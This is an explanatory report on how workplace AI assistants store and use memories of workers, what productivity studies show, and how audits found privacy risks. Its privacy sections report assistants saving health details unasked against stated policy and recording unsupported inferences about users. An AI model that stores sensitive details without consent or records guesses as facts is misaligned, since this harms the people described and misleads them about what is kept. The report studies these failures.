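# Workplace AI assistants that remember: usefulness, privacy, trust and dependence

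## How an assistant remembers a worker

An AI assistant at work is a chat program built on a large language model, which produces text in response to text. Office workers use assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini Enterprise to draft memos, summarise meetings, write code and find files. Early versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Most now have memory, which is information that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations or connected work data and uses in later conversations. A worker who has explained her role, her clients and her preferred memo layout does not have to explain them again. However, the assistant can also use a detail she mentioned in one conversation in another where she would rather it did not appear.

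The application, meaning the software between the user and the model, remembers a worker by storing notes. When a later conversation begins, it copies some of them into the context window, the text the model can take into account when it produces an answer. The model then processes a note such as "prefers short memos" in the same way as it processes the question. The model itself almost never learns from a chat. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a briefing from the law firm ZwillGen, explains that the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training fixes, stay the same whatever a user types. Even within a single conversation, the application resends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one.

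Loomba and Leong conclude from this that notes, which are usually kept in ordinary searchable storage, are much easier to look up, correct or erase than anything a model learned in training. Milam and Gulli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, a Google whitepaper for developers, contrast notes with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning is slow and changes the model itself, while a stored note takes effect as soon as the application adds it to the prompt.

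An application could give the model the worker's whole history instead of notes, but this costs more and takes longer, and models tend to overlook details buried in long inputs. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on two collections of long test conversations. No workers took part, and one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced all the answers. On the first collection, the model answered 57 per cent of questions correctly with the full history and about 80 per cent with short notes from the researchers' own system, which used less than a tenth of the text. On the second, it scored 77 per cent with the full history, better than with four of the five note-based systems, and 83 per cent with the researchers' own. Notes shorten the input, but condensing a conversation can lose details that a later question needs.

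### From a chat to a note and back

Memory systems differ in detail, but most go through the same six steps: select, write, update, retrieve, insert and delete. Milam and Gulli give the fullest account of these steps. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, which documents a service that companies can build into their own assistants, describes much the same sequence.

A language model selects what to remember by reading the conversation and looking for material that fits a list of topics, typically preferences, key facts and goals. If nothing fits, the system stores nothing. Selection may run after every message, after every few messages, at the end of the conversation, or when the user types "remember this". The developer usually decides in advance what is worth keeping. When Microsoft launched memory in Copilot, *Introducing Copilot Memory* (alliparrett, 2025) explained that Copilot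 would keep a stated preference for Python in all data science tasks, but not a one-off request for Python code. At that time, Copilot saved only what a user clearly meant it to keep. By February 2026, Microsoft was telling users that Copilot saves key information from their chats automatically.

The system then writes a short note. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes a user who asks Copilot to remember a dislike of the "passive tense". Copilot stores "Prefers responses written in active voice; dislikes passive tense", which is a model's paraphrase of what the user typed. The system also attaches labels, such as the user's identity and sometimes a link to the source conversation. Some systems keep many separate notes, while others fill in a profile with fixed fields or maintain one running summary.

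To keep its notes consistent, the system compares each new note with similar stored ones, then adds, merges or removes notes. In an example from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a redesigned ChatGPT memory, the note "You're going to Singapore in July" is changed after July to say that the user went. Updating can also make an error permanent. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that infers too much records that the user no longer has the allergy, and the false note affects later recommendations. Milam and Gulli advise developers to trust a detail inferred from conversation less than one the user entered in a form.

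When the worker opens a new conversation, the application retrieves notes that seem relevant. A common method turns every note and the new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. Choosing by closeness alone can bring up old or trivial notes, so Milam and Gulli recommend weighing recency and importance as well. Some assistants load notes at every turn, and others search only when the model calls for it. Both kinds miss relevant notes. In the first of Chen and colleagues' two test collections, the five memory systems retrieved between 42 and 88 per cent of the evidence needed to answer the questions.

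The application next inserts the notes into the context window. It can add them to the system instructions, the standing text that sets out how the model should behave. Notes placed there strongly influence the model, and Milam and Gulli warn that it may relate every topic back to them. If the application places the notes among the messages instead, the model may treat a note as something the user has just said. The user does not normally see the inserted text.

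The last step, deletion, is the least tidy. A note is deleted when the user removes it, it reaches an expiry date, or the system classes it as stale. But a note may combine several conversations, each of which may also have contributed to other notes. Milam and Gulli explain that to remove a single source cleanly, the system has to rebuild the affected notes from the remaining sources, which takes a lot of computing. In many products, deleting a chat doesn't delete the notes drawn from it.

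### Kinds of memory

Vendors use different names for the information they store, and the same name can mean different things in two products. Most of this information falls into five kinds.

Custom instructions are standing directions the user writes for the assistant, such as "keep my emails concise". They contain only what the user typed. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* treats them as separate from memory, though memory can draw on them. Microsoft, however, counts them among Copilot's memories.

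A saved memory is a separate note about the user, which the assistant stores at the user's request or on its own. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, the guide for Gemini Enterprise, gives an example. A worker tells the assistant that a named colleague should review all new proposals for a project, and the assistant stores that sentence with the colleague's email address in it. The worker can later list, change or delete such notes.

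An inferred memory is a detail the system derives from chats or work data without being asked to remember it. For example, if someone mentions an anniversary next week while asking for gift ideas, the assistant may note the date. Patton describes Copilot using chat history to infer lasting insights about the user. Inferred and saved memories overlap, since an assistant can infer something and then save it as a separate note. The difference that matters to a worker in practice is whether she can open the item and read it, or whether it exists only as part of a background summary that the system keeps rewriting.

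An assistant can search past chats without having saved any notes about them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude can look through a user's old conversations and bring passages into the current one, with the search visible on screen. The search returns the original wording, which helps with things that short notes preserve badly, such as a detailed plan or a piece of code. It can also turn up remarks that no rule for selecting notes would have kept.

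Summaries built from email, meetings and documents go furthest beyond what a worker types into the chat. They can include information the worker never gave the assistant, much of it written by other people. Gemini Enterprise extracts insights from email, calendars and documents, and Microsoft Copilot has a similar feature called communication memory. In a notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), Microsoft explains that Copilot condenses a user's emails, chats and meeting transcripts into key highlights, at first to answer questions about people. Each highlight links to its source because the summaries may be wrong. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories* (2025) warns that the source records may also be obsolete or mistaken, which can lead to bad advice, and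 doubts that people check every citation.

Model training is one of three other things that are easy to confuse with memory. It can use the same conversations, but it is a separate process. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from business workspaces, but it may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns that off. A worker who does company business on a personal account may therefore be adding company information to both the assistant's memory and OpenAI's training data.

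A chat log, the stored record of a conversation, can exist whether or not memory is on. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete old chats. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and memory, but the employer may still have a record of it. The assistant remembers something from a log only when a search or summary brings it into a later conversation.

Company-wide document search is harder to distinguish from memory. Copilot's semantic index, for instance, finds files and messages by meaning rather than exact words, within the permissions each user already has. Milam and Gulli compare document search to a librarian with a shared collection, and memory to a personal assistant with a private notebook. The comparison works well for a travel policy that every employee can look up, but less well for an email, which stays searchable even when the assistant saves a summary of it in its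 memory of one worker.

### From personal chatbots to office software

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT's free and paying users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). By September the feature had reached free accounts and the Team and Enterprise plans sold to organisations. ChatGPT wrote these first memories as notes during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on all of a user's past chats.

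Memory in office software followed within months. Microsoft introduced it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in July 2025. Anthropic first offered memory to employers. Its September 2025 announcement, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, presented the feature to Team and Enterprise customers as a way for sales teams to keep client context across deals. Microsoft scheduled communication memory to start rolling out that month and now expects to finish by the end of December 2026. At its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft presented Work IQ, a software layer that connects Copilot to files, emails and calendars and builds memory from a user's interactions, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Expands Copilot's Role in Office, Outlook and Security at Ignite 2025* (2025).

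In March 2026 Patton said that Microsoft would add patterns of activity from Teams, Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In late May Microsoft's *RM551195* (2026), a product roadmap entry, still listed personalisation from such activity as in development. OpenAI and Anthropic both rebuilt their memory systems in 2026. ChatGPT moved from a list of notes towards a continually revised summary, while Claude moved from a daily summary to separate topic notes that it writes as the user chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced the extension of those notes to Cowork, its tool for handing over longer tasks. With either design, workers no longer have to ask the assistant to remember a detail.

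### An account manager from March to June

An invented case shows how the kinds of memory differ in use. In March an account manager asks her assistant for one-page memos. In April she discusses a client who wants a 15 per cent discount before renewing a contract. In May she asks for help arranging three weeks' leave for medical treatment, then emails the request to the personnel department. In June she asks the assistant to draft her self-assessment for the half-yearly review.

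| Kind of memory | What it might hold by June | What could enter the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The one-page rule, if she typed it into the settings; otherwise nothing | Length and layout |
| Saved memories | "Prefers one-page memos"; the client's name and the discount; the leave, if the product saves health matters | The renewal as an achievement, with the price attached |
| Inferred memories | That she handles difficult renewals; perhaps, wrongly, that she relies on discounts to keep clients; that her health limits her hours | A generalisation about her, written as fact |
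| Search over past chats | Her own words from March, April and May | Any detail she typed, including the reason for her leave |
| Summaries of email, meetings and documents | The client's complaints, a colleague's remark in a meeting, her correspondence about leave | Other people's praise or criticism; the leave, even if she never raised it in a chat |

Suppose all five are in use. When she submits her request, the application looks for notes close in meaning to a review of the past six months. The renewal fits well, and the leave may too, since it falls within the period. The draft could come back at exactly one page, with a sentence about keeping a major client "despite a period of medical treatment in May" by agreeing to a 15 per cent discount. The draft might save her an hour, but if she submitted it unchanged, she would give her manager a medical reason for an absence and put a client's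 price into a personnel file.

How likely this is depends on the product and its settings. Claude does not save health matters to memory by default, though a user can allow it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from noting health details unprompted, and it now warns users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. Such filters control what the system writes into its notes, so a search could still find the May conversation in the chat log. If the account manager had used a temporary chat in May, there would be no note and no past chat to search, but a work-data summary could still pick up her email about the leave from her mailbox. The discount is easier to contain. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so if she had discussed the client only in its own project, the note would have stayed there.

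She can delete a sentence about her treatment before she submits the draft. But a note about her health in the context window might also lead the model to describe her second quarter more modestly without mentioning her leave, which is harder to notice. ChatGPT can list the memories it used beneath a response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

### Who has a stake

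Most of these notes are about the account manager, and she wrote many of them. She also stands to lose the most if one is false or turns up in the wrong place. Her employer pays for the assistant and usually decides whether she can use its memory at all. It does this through an administrator, who manages the assistant for the employer and sets what workers may change. The employer gains if she works faster or if her knowledge of the client stays available, and it also reads her self-assessment.

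The vendor builds the system, typically sets the default rules for what the assistant remembers, and usually runs the storage. It has commercial reasons to make memory both useful and hard to give up. When Microsoft introduced Work IQ, it said it was making Copilot "a product you'll love and won't want to work without".

The notes also include colleagues and clients. Anthropic lists the people in a user's work and life among the things Claude remembers, and the Gemini Enterprise example stores a colleague's address because someone else typed his name. The client who asked for the discount may never have used the assistant and may not know that it holds a record of the negotiation. The account manager and, in part, her employer's administrator control the settings for viewing and correcting that record.

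## What workers gain when the assistant remembers

Vendors sell memory mainly as a way to save effort. When Anthropic introduced it to business customers, the company said memory would remove "the need to re-explain context" and that each conversation would improve the next. The announcement included no figures for either claim.

The case for memory at work rests on four premises:

1. Without memory, workers repeat the same background to the assistant.
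2. Memory supplies that background correctly and when the worker needs it.
3. The time this saves exceeds the time workers spend checking memories and repairing mistakes.
4. The work itself improves.

Any one of these premises can be false even if the others are true. For example, an assistant could recall a client's history perfectly and still save the worker no time, because the worker has to check what it recalled.

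### How much workers repeat

Glean, which sells AI software to employers, reports in *The hidden work of making AI usable* that workers spend an average of 2.3 hours a week giving AI the context it lacks. Eberly, in *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*, describes the survey behind the figure, which covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. The workers estimated their own hours, and the survey did not compare assistants with and without memory. "Context" also includes new material that no assistant could remember yet, such as a brief that arrived that morning. The 2.3 hours are therefore closer to an upper limit on the time memory could save than to an estimate of it.

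Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers for *MemoSync*, all of whom regularly use coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on request. Five began a new session either by generating a handover note or by explaining the project again. One found the repeated explaining effortful, and another disliked the handover notes because they "dump everything in there". The researchers chose people who work on several projects at once because they were the most likely to have this problem, so the average office worker probably has less to repeat.

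Workers can also avoid repeating themselves without memory, by typing a lasting rule into custom instructions once or by keeping a page of background to paste in. Memory adds the most when the background changes too often, or seems too minor, for anyone to write it down.

### Whether the right detail comes back

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) tested whether better recall makes an assistant more satisfying to use. They ran Luke, an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini, for four months, from November 2025 to February 2026. Forty people, 37 of them women, wrote to it about their daily lives and were paid for at least an hour a month. They used Luke as a diary, not as an assistant at work.

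The researchers randomly assigned each of the study's 1,872 sessions to one of seven memory conditions. In the first, the model received only a summary of earlier conversations. Three others added the most important 10, 50 or 100 per cent of past messages to the context window. The remaining three searched those same sets and added the ten closest matches.

On standard tests of recall, accuracy ranged from 19.7 per cent with the summary alone to 70.1 per cent with the full history, but users were about equally satisfied with every condition. They rated each session from 1 to 7, and the researchers dropped 11 people, most of whom had given nearly the same score every time. In the remaining 1,270 sessions, every condition's average rating was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary's, a trivial difference next to the normal variation in one person's ratings. The full history needed 22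 times as much input text per session as the summary.

Sumida and colleagues suggest a likely explanation, which is that the model can recall a fact when asked but fail to use it unprompted. They collected 72 moments at which a user referred back to an earlier conversation or tested Luke's memory of one, and gave the model the full history. It correctly answered 78.8 per cent of direct questions about the relevant facts, but mentioned 7.9 per cent of those facts in its ordinary replies. For example, when one user planned to relax to some music that Luke had recommended, the model wished the user a peaceful moment and named none of the music, although it could list the artists when asked.

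The 7.9 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a good reply rarely needs every fact. On a more lenient measure, 22.2 per cent of replies written with the full history showed at least some memory of the topic. For GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the figure was 53.4 per cent with only the summary. Giving any of the models more history made little difference.

Ratings were about half a standard deviation higher in sessions where Luke did pick up the reference. That finding comes from 48 sessions with 16 people, and the researchers could not randomise whether Luke succeeded, so something else about those conversations may explain it. When Luke brought up the past without a cue, ratings were no higher on average, and in the eight sessions where it did so at a bad moment, they were about half a standard deviation lower.

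Every condition in the study included a summary, so it compared more memory with less and can't show that memory is useless. A diary is also an odd test for office software. Someone writing about a bad day may want sympathy more than recall, whereas an account manager who has asked for one-page memos will notice at once when she gets three pages. Still, the result gives employers a reason to distrust recall scores as a measure of usefulness, because an assistant may be able to state a client's deadline when asked and still leave it out of the project plan.

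#### Details that have gone out of date

Suppose the account manager's assistant has noted that one client's contracts go to a buyer called Daniel. In July, while asking about something else, the account manager mentions that the client's finance department now signs everything, but she doesn't say that Daniel has stopped signing. Unless the assistant infers this, it may address the next renewal to him.

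*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios like this one, drawn from everyday life rather than work, and involved no users. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall, but its result depended heavily on the wording of the request. In the simpler scenarios, where the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one, it recognised 92 per cent of outdated facts when asked whether they still held. When the request took the old fact for granted, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day", it caught only 30 per cent. In the harder scenarios, where a change in one fact undermined another, the figures were 69 and 14 per cent. A worker who types "draft the renewal for Daniel" is also taking the old fact for granted.

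Better search would not have fixed most of these errors. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in the test, found the newer information in more than three-quarters of the cases where the researchers asked about the old fact or assumed it, but it had kept the old note as well. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that decides which old notes to retire as soon as new information arrives. With the same small model, accuracy rose from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Newer models have replaced the ones in the test, so the scores are probably out of date, but the prototype suggests that vendors can remove many stale memories through better design.

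#### Details that do not belong

Even a correct memory can make an answer worse if it is irrelevant to the request. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve notes even when none is relevant, and that models then work those notes into their replies. Assistants that operate other software also have this problem. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that adding personal memories made these agents fail more often when filling in the details of an action.

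An easy partial remedy is to group memories by area of life before showing them to the model, instead of supplying one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with *PersistBench* (2026), which checks whether memories from one area improperly influence answers about another. The best method reduced such influence by 8.8 per cent on average across seven models. The paper also examines sycophancy, which stored beliefs can encourage and which matters more for trust than for saving time. None of these tests involved workers.

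### Time saved and time lost

A hypothetical example shows how the third premise could hold or fail. Suppose a worker spends three minutes repeating context, six times a day, on 220 working days a year. That comes to 66 hours a year, or 1.5 hours a week, which is well below the figure in Glean's survey.

Suppose memory removes all of this repetition. The worker spends two minutes a day reviewing what the assistant has stored, or 7.3 hours a year. Memory also causes 22 errors a year, such as the letter to Daniel, and each takes 45 minutes to notice, trace and fix, for a total of 16.5 hours. The net gain is 66 − 7.3 − 16.5, or about 42 hours a year, roughly a working week.

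If each error takes up 45 minutes, about 78 errors would use up the 58.7 hours left after reviewing. The assistant supplies context 1,320 times a year in this example, so the worker breaks even if it goes wrong about one time in 17. Changing one assumption at a time changes the result considerably.

| Assumption | Repetition avoided (hours a year) | Net result (hours a year) | Errors that erase the gain |
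|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 66 | +42 | 78 |
| Memory supplies only half the context needed | 33 | +9 | 34 |
| Each error takes two hours to fix | 66 | +15 | 29 |
| The worker would otherwise paste in a prepared page, taking 30 seconds | 11 | −13 | 5 |

The last row favors the prepared page by assuming that it needs no upkeep and is always correct. Even so, the value of an assistant's memory depends heavily on what the worker would do without it, and it may save very little for someone who already keeps good notes.

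These sums include only the errors that someone notices. A wrong price that reaches a client takes none of the worker's time until the client complains. The figures for reviewing and for errors also depend on each other, because a worker who never reviews the stored notes saves 7.3 hours but will probably run into more mistakes later.

Most people seem to make that choice. Of the 12 developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed, 11 rarely looked at individual memories, and 10 typically checked memory only after a result had gone wrong. One opened the list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. Workers in Glean's survey saved about 11 hours a week through automation but already spent 6.4 hours making AI usable, which includes supplying context and checking and correcting output. Memory might reduce the time spent supplying context but add to the time spent checking and correcting,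 and the survey can't show which effect is larger.

Software can make memories easier to review. Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync, an add-on for coding agents that prompts the developer to approve each new memory. Before the agent starts, MemoSync lists the memories the agent is about to use, and afterwards it reports whether the agent followed them.

The researchers compared MemoSync with two other kinds of memory in an experiment with 132 people who had used AI coding tools, recruited through an online platform. One comparison group had automatic memory modelled on products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The other had a plain text file that both the participant and the agent could edit. Everyone built parts of two rental websites over four sessions, and the typical participant finished the study in a little over two hours. Participants with MemoSync inspected memory about 70 times on average,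 compared with seven times for those with automatic memory and nine for those with the file. They also made about 25 changes or approvals, while the other groups averaged fewer than one. Yet the researchers detected no difference in working time, and participants with MemoSync did not report a heavier workload.

Two hours is too short to show whether people would keep doing this. Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and several wanted it to ask for confirmation less often. One thought the system should save a stated naming preference without asking.

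### Whether the work improves

In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored the software that each participant produced. The MemoSync group earned 59.8 per cent of the available points, the text-file group 51.1 per cent and the automatic-memory group 47.7 per cent. Automatic memory, which scored lowest, is the closest of the three to what most office assistants offer. The researchers suspect that its short summaries and 50-entry limit discarded details that the agent could have reused.

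Because all three groups had memory, the experiment cannot show whether memory is better than no memory. While preparing the tasks, the researchers ran the same agent with no accumulated memory and no participant, and it averaged about 50 per cent. The comparison is not fair because no person took part in that run, but it gives no sign that automatic memory improved the quality of the work.

MemoSync was also ahead in the first session, when there were no earlier sessions to remember, so part of its advantage probably came from making people review their requirements as they worked. In the last session, the MemoSync group's score relative to the task average rose while the other two groups' scores fell, which was the clearest sign of a benefit over time. The difference from automatic memory was statistically significant, but the difference from the text file was not.

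#### Memory for one person or for everyone

In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with and without memory, but tested them with synthetic users rather than people. At Amazon, they paired five of these users with seven agents on programming and spreadsheet tasks. Their system, MIXUA, records lessons from each attempt and determines who receives them. A lesson can apply to one user with one agent, to one user with every agent, to everyone who uses a particular agent, or to everybody.

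Each synthetic user also had document preferences, such as date format and section order, and stated them only in the first of three rounds. The researchers measured how many tasks the agents passed and how often they still followed the preferences.

| Where the system keeps memory | Gain in tasks passed over no memory (percentage points) | Preferences followed later (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 11 |
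| With one user and one agent | 4.3 | 80 |
| With one user, across agents | 8.8 | 37 |
| With one agent, across users | 5.1 | 12 |
| In one store shared by all | 11.5 | 11 |
| In all four places, with regular review | 16.3 | 89 |

A single shared memory store helped the agents complete tasks but did not help with individual preferences. Memory limited to one user and one agent preserved most preferences but passed on few lessons about the tasks. An employer who uses only a shared store may therefore see higher output, while each worker still has to repeat how she likes her documents.

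The gains partly reflect practice, since most attempts in the later rounds repeated a task from the first. In a separate run with random tasks, MIXUA's pass rate on tasks that no user and agent had tried before was still 10.1 percentage points higher than with no memory, compared with a gain of 5.5 points for a single shared store. With all four kinds of memory and regular review, the cost per task rose about elevenfold, most of it for writing and processing memories.

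Memory saved the effort of repeating preferences, but repeating them was still more reliable. On a final set of new tasks, agents followed 99 per cent of preferences when the researchers stated them again, and between 84 and 90 per cent with MIXUA's memory after review.

Not every test finds an improvement. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a small coding agent attempted the same tasks with and without a reminder of its last finding. With the reminder, it solved four more of the first 48 tasks but five fewer of the next 50. Running the agent twice without the reminder changed its score by 6.3 percentage points through chance alone. The test was too small to detect an effect of less than about 17 points, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

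In a test of memory, the choice of tasks matters as much as their number. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) explains that when test questions are unrelated, an answer to one cannot help with the next. If memory seems to help in such a test, the cause is more likely to be a flaw in the method than a real effect. An employer testing memory should therefore use recurring work, such as a monthly report for the same client, over several weeks.

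#### The missing field trial

No published field trial appears to have compared employees whose assistant remembers them with employees using the same assistant with memory switched off. The nearest is a test by GitHub (2026), a code-hosting service, which compared versions of its Copilot coding tools with and without memory among developers doing their everyday work. Developers accepted 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83 per cent without. For the tool that comments on other people's code, positive feedback rose from 75 to 77 per cent with memory.

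This result comes from comparing real workers, which makes it more persuasive than a laboratory score. However, GitHub was testing its own product, and it published neither the number of developers nor a measure of the time they saved. The memory also concerned the code, not the person. A typical entry records that a version number must match in three files and lists the lines where the number appears. Before using the entry, the agent checks those lines and corrects the memory if the code has changed. Much of what an office assistant remembers cannot be checked this way. The account manager's taste in memos, or a client's reluctance to discuss price, may exist only in her head and in the assistant's notes.

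Studies of AI in general report larger gains, but they measure the effect of using AI and do not isolate the effect of memory. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on productivity, found improvements of roughly 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which usually require little background, so there is least evidence on the long, complicated projects where memory ought to help most.

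*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) analysed activity in Microsoft 365 at several large international companies. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions in productivity applications such as Word rose by 21.2 per cent and actions in communication applications rose by 7.1 per cent. More actions in Word do not necessarily mean better documents, and the analysis did not separate people whose assistants had memory from people whose assistants did not.

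In *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Of those who had used it at work in the previous week, a quarter put the saving at less than an hour and 31 per cent at one to two hours. The question covered AI as a whole, so the answers don't show how much of that time memory saved.

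## What the memory contains and when its use breaches privacy

A memory can be accurate, save a worker time and still breach her privacy. The account manager did have medical treatment in May, so a draft self-assessment that mentions it is accurate. To explain what is wrong with the draft, we need an account of privacy that doesn't require the information to be false, or even secret.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

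The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in 2004. On this view, people respect privacy when they pass on information according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. A patient expects a doctor to describe a symptom to a specialist, but not to the patient's landlord. Hannoon and colleagues stress that the theory is based on roles, purposes and norms rather than on a division between public and private information.

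*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents in simulated offices, describes any flow of information with five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Changing one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

| Parameter | Leave request in May | Self-assessment in June |
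|---|---|---|
| Subject | The account manager | The account manager |
| Sender | The account manager | The account manager, using the assistant's text |
| Recipient | The personnel department | Her manager |
| Type of information | The medical reason for an absence | The medical reason for an absence |
| Terms | In confidence, to arrange leave | To judge her performance |

Her manager presumably knows that she was away for three weeks, and nobody would object to the dates alone. The reason for her absence is a different type of information, which she gave to other people for another purpose. Only she can read the draft while it is on her screen, so the breach happens if she submits it without noticing the sentence that gives the reason. An assistant that sends messages by itself would remove her chance to catch it.

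Privacy in this sense differs from both secrecy and data security. She can object to the treatment being mentioned in her review even though the personnel department, her doctor and perhaps a friend on her team already know about it. Data security means keeping out people who have no permission to see the data, but an assistant can keep its notes in well-protected storage and still copy one into the wrong document.

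The theory works best where norms are well established, and few norms cover what people tell an assistant. A worker might think of the assistant as a notepad, a secretary or a company record, and each comparison suggests different rules for handling the information. It is therefore easier to show that a note has reached the wrong person than that the assistant should never have stored it.

### What researchers found in stored memories

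In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memories in ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. The participants had obtained their histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They came from an online recruitment platform, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three-quarters were men. About a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe. The histories of 65 participants contained memories, 2,050 in all.

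To establish who had initiated each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4 per cent, and concluded that ChatGPT had initiated the other 96 per cent. A word search misses indirect requests such as "from now on, call me Sam", so ChatGPT's true share may be slightly lower.

They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the GDPR's definitions and asked it to label the memories. It found personal data in 28 per cent and special-category data in 7 per cent. Special-category data, which includes data about health, religion and political opinions, has stricter legal protection. More than a third of participants had health information in memory. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 143 memories. If the labels are right, then even if all 84 requested memories were sensitive, ChatGPT must have saved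 about 60 other sensitive memories unasked, against OpenAI's stated policy.

The labels are far from certain. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time but with GPT-4o only 74 per cent. The legal definition of personal data is also broad. Read literally, "any information relating to an identifiable person" includes almost every note attached to a named account. The 28 per cent is better understood as the share of notes that GPT-4o classified as personal based on their wording.

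GPT-4o found psychological information, such as emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs, in 52 per cent of the memories, and agreed with the researchers on this category 93 per cent of the time. Much of this information is less intimate than the label suggests, since nearly three-quarters of the memories containing it recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. "Prefers one-page memos" would count as psychological information, as would one of the researchers' examples, a note that someone fears failure when making career decisions.

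Dash and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the memories were grounded in what users had said, based on comparing the words in each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories. A long history will contain many of the same words by chance, and the figure fell to 47 per cent when the researchers used only the message that triggered the memory. For a more informative check, they used GPT-4o to assess whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77 per cent as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that were not available to GPT-4o. Others went beyond what the user had said. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless,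 but a similar guess about why an employee keeps moving her meetings might harm her.

People used these accounts for work-related tasks such as writing a cover letter, but they were not workplace accounts. An employee's work account probably contains less about her hobbies and more about her colleagues and clients, so the percentages may not apply to it.

#### Health information

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026), Zaman and Hoque carried out a larger audit focused on health, using 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. With Llama 3.3, a model they could run on their own computers, they found personal health information in 21 per cent of the conversations and labelled 7,051 memory entries from 766 of these people. A separate search for phrases such as "remember this" suggested that ChatGPT had saved 95 per cent of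 the entries without a direct request, almost the same share as Dash and colleagues found among a very different group of users.

Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41 per cent of the memory entries, which is probably too high. Llama also scored 82 per cent of the entries as carrying no risk, but the instructions reserved that score for entries without personal health information, so the two results contradict each other. Of the supposed disclosures, 62 per cent were details such as age, gender or occupation, and another 17 per cent were habits such as diet and exercise. The rest, about 8 per cent of all entries, concerned symptoms, stigmatised conditions, named clinics and similar matters. The equivalent figure from Dash and colleagues' labels is about 4 per cent.

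Even the narrower count may include people who were not ill. The researchers told Llama to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. A worker who looked up a drug's side effects for a colleague without saying so could therefore count as the patient. Two researchers checked 200 of Llama's labels and judged 94 per cent correct.

The paper argues that memory turns temporary complaints into lasting traits. In one example, with details altered to protect the user, ChatGPT recorded that someone "experiences a persistent dry cough", a note that could easily remain after the cough had gone. Similarly, a note that the account manager "is undergoing medical treatment" would be true in May but misleading by the time of her review. The evidence for this concern is stronger than for the paper's further claim that memory disproportionately keeps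 the riskiest details. The figures don't support that claim, because the two highest risk levels accounted for 3.6 per cent of both conversations and memory entries.

#### Differences between products

Both audits used ChatGPT's older list of separate memories. According to Zaman and Hoque, the data users could export in September 2026 no longer seemed to include these entries, so researchers would struggle to repeat either audit on the current system.

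Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, avoided this problem by inventing two users with about 83 personal details each. In June and July 2026 they tested the free versions of five consumer assistants, working the details into ordinary conversations that never asked the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chats and checked what remained by opening the memory page and asking the assistant directly.

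ChatGPT had kept 81 per cent of the details, including about nine in ten of those concerning health. Copilot had kept 40 per cent, Gemini 34 per cent and Claude 31 per cent, although Claude had kept every financial detail. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20 per cent fewer details than the researchers found in total. Few real people would tell an assistant so much about themselves in so few conversations, so these percentages show how much each product keeps of what it is told, not what a typical memory contains. The business versions may behave differently.

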